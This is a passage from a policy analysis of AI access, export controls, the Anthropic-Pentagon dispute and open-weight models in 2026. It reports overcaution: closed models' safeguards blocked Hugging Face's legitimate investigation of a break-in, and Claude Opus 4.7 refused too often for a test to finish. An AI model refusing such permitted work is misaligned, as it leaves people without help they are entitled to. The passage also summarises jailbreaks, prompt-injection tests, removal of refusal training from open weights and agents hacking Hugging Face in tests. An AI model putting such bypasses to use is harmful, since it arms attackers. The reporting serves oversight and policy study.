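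Those words about infrastructure matter in EU law. A company that wants access to a dominant rival's facilities has traditionally had to show that it can't do business without them. ICLE notes that smaller assistants depend on WhatsApp to reach people much more than ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity do, so under that test Meta could cite ChatGPT's success elsewhere as evidence that assistants can do without WhatsApp. In February 2025, however, the EU's highest court relaxed the test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. Google had excluded an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers. The court ruled that if a dominant company builds a platform for others to use, shutting one of them out can be illegal even if that company could survive without the platform.

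The Commission very rarely issues interim orders. Its competition chief, Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the previous one was in 2019. The order against Meta came less than five months after the ban took effect. Ribera argued that the market might tip before an ordinary investigation finished, and that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. That made the order quick to carry out, whereas Google has to build new functions and a certification scheme.

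*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use for free a product that European businesses paid for. The complaint has some force, because an order meant to protect small challengers also saves money for OpenAI, which has more than a billion users. But Meta itself had set the earlier terms, and the Commission could not easily have favoured small assistants without writing a new price list for WhatsApp.

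Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The full text of the order appeared on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access. The investigation continues, and the order doesn't require Meta to remove the Meta AI button that first drew the Italian authority's attention.

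## Who may use the strongest models: restricted releases and US government control

The EU gave Google a say over which AI assistants can operate an Android phone, because a hijacked assistant could do serious harm. In 2026 model providers similarly began deciding who could use their strongest models, which had become good enough at finding software weaknesses to help both defenders and attackers. In June the US government also began deciding who could use them.

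### Anthropic's list of partners

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about 50 organisations so that they could fix flaws in their software before criminals had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but set aside up to $100 million in free credits. Amazon, which resold the model, also limited it to approved organisations. It gave priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

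By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

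Choosing partners by how many people an attack would hurt is a sensible rule. But Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's best model for ordinary programming, so Apple, Google and Microsoft got a better tool than their smaller competitors could buy. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic. Both would belong on any list of companies whose software the public depends on, so their inclusion isn't evidence of favouritism, which would be easier to hide among the less obvious choices.

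On 9 June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking or sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. The change was probably less sudden than it looks, because testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks by then, but Anthropic alone decided when those safeguards were good enough.

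Customers who aren't approved to use Mythos now miss much less. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards, and security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. Mythos costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

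### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI put its model on general sale but restricted what the model would do for people the company hadn't checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Version | Who could use it in May 2026 | Security work it would do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Defensive advice, with refusals for many requests that could help an attacker |
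| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Security workers whom OpenAI had vetted | Most defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking that a fix works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group defending critical infrastructure | Authorised tests that imitate an attack |

Even vetted users could not get help with stealing passwords, spreading malicious software or attacking other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to use a phishing-resistant login, since a criminal who took over an approved account would gain its permissions.

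OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. The Decoder reported that it performed about as well as Mythos in cyberattack tests. So OpenAI was already selling a model close to the one Anthropic was withholding from the public, and was relying on refusals to make its model safe.

OpenAI's approach fails if someone tricks the public model, and Anthropic's fails if someone gets in through an approved organisation. Such a breach may already have happened. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. If each approved organisation had a 0.5 per cent chance of such a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 22 per cent with 50 organisations and 63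 per cent with 200. A shorter list lowers this risk but leaves more organisations without the tool.

The best public evidence that these models need some restriction came later. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat one of the institute's test networks in April, but that network was small and weakly defended. The December test favoured the attacker, because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so a criminal could afford many failed attempts.

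OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with its safeguards on. The danger depends on how often people get past them, which the institute's test can't measure because it was run with the safeguards off.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation would be voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that the order cited no law that would have allowed the government to impose such a requirement, and predicted that courts would quickly stop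 any attempt to impose one.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used another law, this time one controlling exports of sensitive technology. In a letter that Anthropic received at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not tell which customers were American. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the company did so that night.

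The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, meaning a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the report of the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to stop a release, every provider's new models would be halted, because nobody can make a model completely resistant.

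Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim about other models was easy to test. A government laboratory could have given the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared the answers within a day or two. If GPT-5.5 had done as well, the case for withdrawing only Anthropic's models would have failed.

On 26 June the department let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it restored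 access on 1 July.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the secret framework

OpenAI never received such a letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration gave it the go-ahead for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

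| Model | Who restricted it | Who could use it meanwhile | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | From April |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Nobody | 12 June to 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department as well | Nobody at first, then some US organisations from 26 June | Government limits from 12 June to 1 July |
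| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners known to the government | 26 June to 8 July |

The government finished its framework at the start of August but has not published it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis. Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

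On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list of withheld documents, which total 60 pages, seven of them the framework. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify the partners whom officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI's limited launch and the latest from 17 September, so officials were still approving partners well after the two disputes of June. For the legal basis, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order, which it also withheld.

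The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Secrecy about the names is easier to defend, because publishing them would show criminals who want early access whom to attack. Anthropic had nevertheless published the names of its own launch partners in April. Keeping all seven pages of the rules secret is harder to justify. Some lines may describe which abilities worry the security agencies, and officials could black those out. Companies planning a release need to know the rest, as do judges deciding whether the government followed the rules.

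### Whether this amounts to licensing

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles give one person's view, but people who disagree with him about much else have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), from a think tank that is usually friendlier to the technology industry, argued in June that the order was really setting up an involuntary system of approval before release. Transformer called it "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

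The system resembles licensing in that OpenAI could hardly treat a request to delay as optional after the government had withdrawn a rival's product overnight. In other respects it falls short of licensing. Someone who applies for a driving licence can read the rules, take the same test as other applicants and challenge a refusal. The laboratories may have seen the rules for their models, but the public hasn't, and nobody has shown that officials apply them equally.

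The government's case is stronger than its secrecy suggests. If a model's safeguards fail, criminals can use it that day, and nobody can undo a break-in at a hospital. A company that earns money from a model should not be the only judge of whether its safeguards work. Officials may also know of threats they can't discuss. Fable 5 was available again in 19 days, with more safeguards. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

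The government could do this because few companies provide the strongest models. Officials sent one letter to Anthropic, and by midnight a model that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable. By comparison, courts took years to make Apple accept usable payment links. With fifty comparable providers, the government would have had to find out which ones sold a model with the same weakness and write to each. It could not have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework does not cover such models.

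The government issued the order quickly, without the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably rational even if it would have won in court. A provider that loses $10 million a day while its model is off would lose $600 million waiting 60 days for a ruling, but $180 million if officials lifted the ban after 18 days in return for changes. Courts may therefore review few of these orders, including the unlawful ones.

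The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a future administration would use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. It prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have done with the Commerce Department since 2024. But the government and Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before its release, and this did not prevent the clash in June because they had not agreed what result would stop a launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Delays of 12 and 19 days seem too short to do that alone. Not knowing whether the next delay will last three weeks or six months would do more harm, since customers can't build a business on a model that may suddenly become unavailable.

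Several of the critics want a stronger law rather than no control. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order has the right structure and should be mandatory. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could let officials act within hours and make their order expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge who had seen the secret evidence renewed it. It could also require officials to run the same test on competing models, which would help show whether they were acting on the danger or singling out one company.

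### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government had singled out Anthropic four months before the export order. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's contract terms barred using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

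In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to give in. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

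Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, with conflicting results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin found that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts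 to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) observed that the government's interest in the model undercut its claim that the company was a danger.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it stops working. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one indefinitely. The majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Defense News' *US appeals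 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

That fear is reasonable, and tool makers that depend on a single model provider share it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company can't become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide how to fight. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by changing suppliers, which both sides agreed it was free to do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. Barring contractors from using Claude for civilian work added little protection and made the penalty much harsher.

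Dissenting Judge Karen Henderson described what the ruling means for whichever company replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". During the hearing, the judges in the majority had described AI models as unpredictable and a "black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is true of every provider's models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

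The dispute shows that officials have been willing to use security powers to win an argument over a contract, and that judges disagree about whether the law allows it. Courts can sometimes act quickly, since Lin blocked the measures before her while the case went on. The appeals court refused to do the same in April because it didn't want to manage military procurement during a war. The dispute doesn't prove that the June export order was another punishment. The government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back a model, and it lifted the order against Anthropic within three weeks.

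Competition worked against Anthropic's limits. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. A provider's refusal to allow a dangerous use has little effect if the customer can get nearly the same model from another provider. If Claude had been the only adequate model, the Pentagon would have had more reason to accept the two limits, but also more reason to force Anthropic to drop them.

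### Who goes without

Suppose a regional chain of clinics is not on any list of approved users. It benefits when Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, because the clinics receive the update. But no approved user will examine the booking system that the chain's own programmers wrote ten years ago. Glasswing's first partners found an average of more than 200 serious flaws each in about two months, and there is no reason to think that organisations off the list had safer software. Attackers may have a similar model before the clinics do. Anthropic expected other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

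Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but its access list in June had about 200 names. It offered everyone else a security product built on a weaker public model, which is useful but not equivalent.

Access alone would not protect the clinics. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A programmer who can repair five a week would need 40 weeks to repair 200, and anyone who stole a report listing them all could use it to attack the clinic. Small organisations may gain more from paid help with repairs, or from a security company that uses the model for many clients, than from their own access to the model.

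Which security companies get access therefore matters. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, and a smaller competitor without it would have found fewer flaws for its customers and might have lost some of those customers. An outside appeals process for customers who lose access could also cover rejected applicants, which would reduce this advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept applications now, so a firm rejected by one can apply to the other.

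Foreign organisations have fewer ways to contest US policy, since they can't vote it out and have little prospect of challenging it in an American court. In June the Commerce Department treated a Danish hospital the same as a criminal gang because both were foreign, and it restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5 first. Conner lists as an open question whether the August framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

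The government's list could also stop American firms from turning to a second provider when the first refuses them. If officials approve the first users of every new model, a security company they leave off will get both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models late. While the names and criteria stay secret, the company may never learn that anyone considered it. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which one political party's national committee becomes a trusted partner before an election and the other's doesn't. There is no evidence that this has happened, but all 28 of the partner records are withheld, so nobody outside the government and the companies could tell.

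## Open-weight models

A company that a model provider or the US government has kept off an access list can still download an open-weight model, and by late 2026 it has many to choose from. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, which weakens gatekeepers but also makes it impossible to withdraw a dangerous model.

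### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. On a general index that merges many tests, Epoch AI found the best open models an average of four months behind in early 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with an American model from December 2025.

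Other estimates cover only cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They come from two publications by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Skills | Open model | Months behind |
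|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4, or 5 counting from the release of its weights |

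Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models* used results from 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, or its questions can leak into their training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

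The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 78 per cent of tasks, ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71 per cent. On Amazon's own coding tasks, which it kept out of Ergo's training data, Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, Ergo 65, Kimi K3.1 Pro 59 and Mistral's Large 4 39. On Amazon's longest tasks, Ergo passed 21 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73. Ergo may have an advantage on tasks from Amazon's own business, so its real gap with the Claude models could be wider.

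Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can also make it look smaller than it is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. When the best closed models improve faster, the same lag in months becomes a larger difference in ability.

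### Do they hold prices down?

Open models limit what a closed provider can charge, because customers will leave if its model isn't worth the extra cost to them. Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, costs an average of $1.41 per task on Amazon's coding test. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts this at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which implies about $14 per task for Opus. Opus fails about 20 fewer tasks per hundred, and how much that is worth depends on what it costs to have a programmer repair a failed task.

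| Cost of repairing a failed task | Most that a customer should pay per task for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| $20 | $5.40 |
| $60 | $13.40 |
| $100 | $21.40 |
| $200 | $41.40 |

The closed model is worth its price once a failure costs more than about $63. Ergo therefore puts pressure on prices for routine work, but much less where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

By Menlo's figures, open-weight models account for 19 per cent of the tokens American businesses use and 4 per cent of their spending on models. An average token from an open-weight model therefore costs about 18 per cent as much as one from a closed model, although Menlo may miss some of the costs of firms that run models on their own machines.

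Among small, cheap models, open and closed ones compete closely. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven tests and found DeepSeek's model more cost-efficient on five. It cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more, depending on the test (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The evidence that open models compete with the strongest closed models is weaker. Anthropic cut the price of its best cyber model by about two-thirds between April and November, but cheaper computing or competition from OpenAI could explain the cut as well as open models could.

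Start-ups seem to use open models far more than large firms do. Brookings quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, who estimated in March that there was an 80 per cent chance that a start-up seeking the firm's support was using a Chinese open model. This was one investor's impression. Brookings added that programmers inside large companies used these models very little. Large firms may be starting to take an interest. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that consultancies that install Amazon's products are exploring whether customisable models could help clients control their costs.

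### Could a firm that was cut off switch?

If a provider gave a coding-tool company five days' notice that it was cutting its access, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, the company could start renting Ergo the same day through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Its tool would get worse but keep working. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo does better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models.

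Adapting the tool to Ergo would still take time, but a company that had already tested an open model as a standby could switch much faster. It would also have a stronger bargaining position before any cut-off, because the provider would know that withdrawing access could no longer close the business.

Running such a model independently is harder. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). If each parameter takes one byte, holding the model would take at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and would take at least fifteen. Handling users' requests would take more memory. Most firms that lost access to a closed model would therefore rent an open one from a cloud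 company.

### What stays concentrated

Companies that publish weights also have to pay for training. Amazon and Alibaba have large cloud businesses, so they can give a model away and earn money from running it. Z.ai is smaller, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. A firm that builds on open weights can keep its copy for ever, but within a year it will need someone to pay for a better model, and the developer may decide not to publish its weights.

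A few companies also control chips and hosting. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, as quoted by Slashdot, was unsure how easily other companies could run it at first. A tool maker that moved from Claude to Ergo on Amazon's cloud would have replaced one large supplier with another, which is also an investor in Anthropic. But if Amazon treated it badly, the tool maker could move the same model to a different host, which no customer can do with Claude unless Anthropic agrees.

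Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the site, and Ergo is also available there. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. If an attacker replaced a popular model with an altered copy, the copy could reach thousands of companies before anyone noticed. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file elsewhere, so users can check their downloads.

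Licences can restrict what companies do with the weights. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3 instead of using a standard one, and The Rundown AI mentions licence trade-offs with Ergo. American firms also have to consider politics, because Washington has accused the makers of the best-known Chinese models of stealing from American laboratories.

### The safety tools that disappear

UK AISI points out that publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's power to monitor users, ban them, strengthen the model's filters or withdraw it. The developer can release a corrected version, but criminals can keep the old one.

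When a business rents an open model from a hosting company, some oversight remains because the host can monitor its customers and close accounts. A criminal with the skill to run the model on private machines avoids this, so oversight is weakest for the users who most need monitoring.

Once a model's weights are released, the main safeguard that remains is its training to refuse dangerous requests. UK AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. Official tests have also found weak refusals in unaltered models.

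CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused requests to develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber or biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

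GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its users. CAISI tried publicly known attacks that hide instructions in emails and documents, and none hijacked the model. It resisted more persistent attacks for longer than other open models, but not for as long as American closed models. These results matter to a business choosing an assistant, but a hospital worried about criminals would care more about whether the model refuses harmful requests.

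### What outsiders gain

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai, unlike the provider of a closed model, could not block the test or adjust the model during it. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI says some safety research, including its own work on how models function internally, requires the weights.

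A firm with its own copy of a model also doesn't depend on a provider's judgement about what is dangerous. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use American models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The closed providers' filters had treated a victim like an attacker, and Hugging Face could not wait for an appeal.

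Open weights also make censorship harder. A government that wanted to remove an app from American iPhones had to persuade only Apple, but no company can remove an open model from every machine. A developer can still decide what the model avoids discussing, and CAISI found censorship in DeepSeek's models in 2025. Other people can retrain a model to undo this, although most users will probably never know that the model is censored.

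### How much danger a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could cause without it. Suppose 300 criminals can use a new open model to break into companies. If 60 of them could already get the same help by tricking a closed model or stealing a customer's account, the release adds 240 attackers. If an equally good open model is already available, the release adds almost none.

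Until recently, this argument made open releases look fairly safe. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the software it was attacking, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites these results as a sign that the alarm over open models may be exaggerated.

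Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and by the company's own figures it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of this skill. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In December UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to approved organisations. Neither model completed the hardest network.

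Anthropic has made the most detailed case that these releases increase risk. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned that open models with advanced cyber capabilities would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

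Both companies sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but government institutes, which sell no models, agree with them that open models are becoming more capable and have weak safeguards. It is less certain how well closed models resist a determined attacker. Anthropic's test shows that simple attacks on Claude fail, but someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June. Any such method that works reliably reduces the extra danger of an open release.

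Open models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues accept. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it has offered to scan open-source software for its maintainers. A chain of clinics that is on no provider's access list could use GLM-5.3 to check its old booking system.

Attackers can start using an open-weight model the day they download it, while defenders need months to repair the flaws it finds. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. A programmer who can repair five flaws a week would have fixed ten in that time. The delay would have to be much longer to give small organisations real protection, and Z.ai would lose users to other open models while it lasted.

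Marginal risk also looks smaller when people consider one release at a time. If a similar model is due in three months, a developer can truthfully say that its release brings the danger forward by only three months. The developer of the next model can say the same, yet within a year criminals have a much stronger tool. A regulator would learn more by estimating how the whole series of releases affects the time defenders have to prepare. By that measure, UK AISI's estimate that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is bad news, although its December results suggest the gap has since stayed about the same.

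### Distillation and the accusations against six Chinese firms

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and trains their own model to produce similar output. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. At $40 per million tokens, five billion tokens of answers would cost $200,000.

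Laboratories often distil their own large models into cheaper ones without controversy, but copying a competitor's model against its terms is disputed. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and made distillation the core of their strategy. The firms allegedly got around bans on Chinese customers by using networks of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and buying subscriptions in bulk for teams to share.

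The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. That weakens the argument that anyone can train a near-frontier model for a few million dollars. If DeepSeek relied on answers from American models, its low costs depended partly on what other companies had spent to develop those models.

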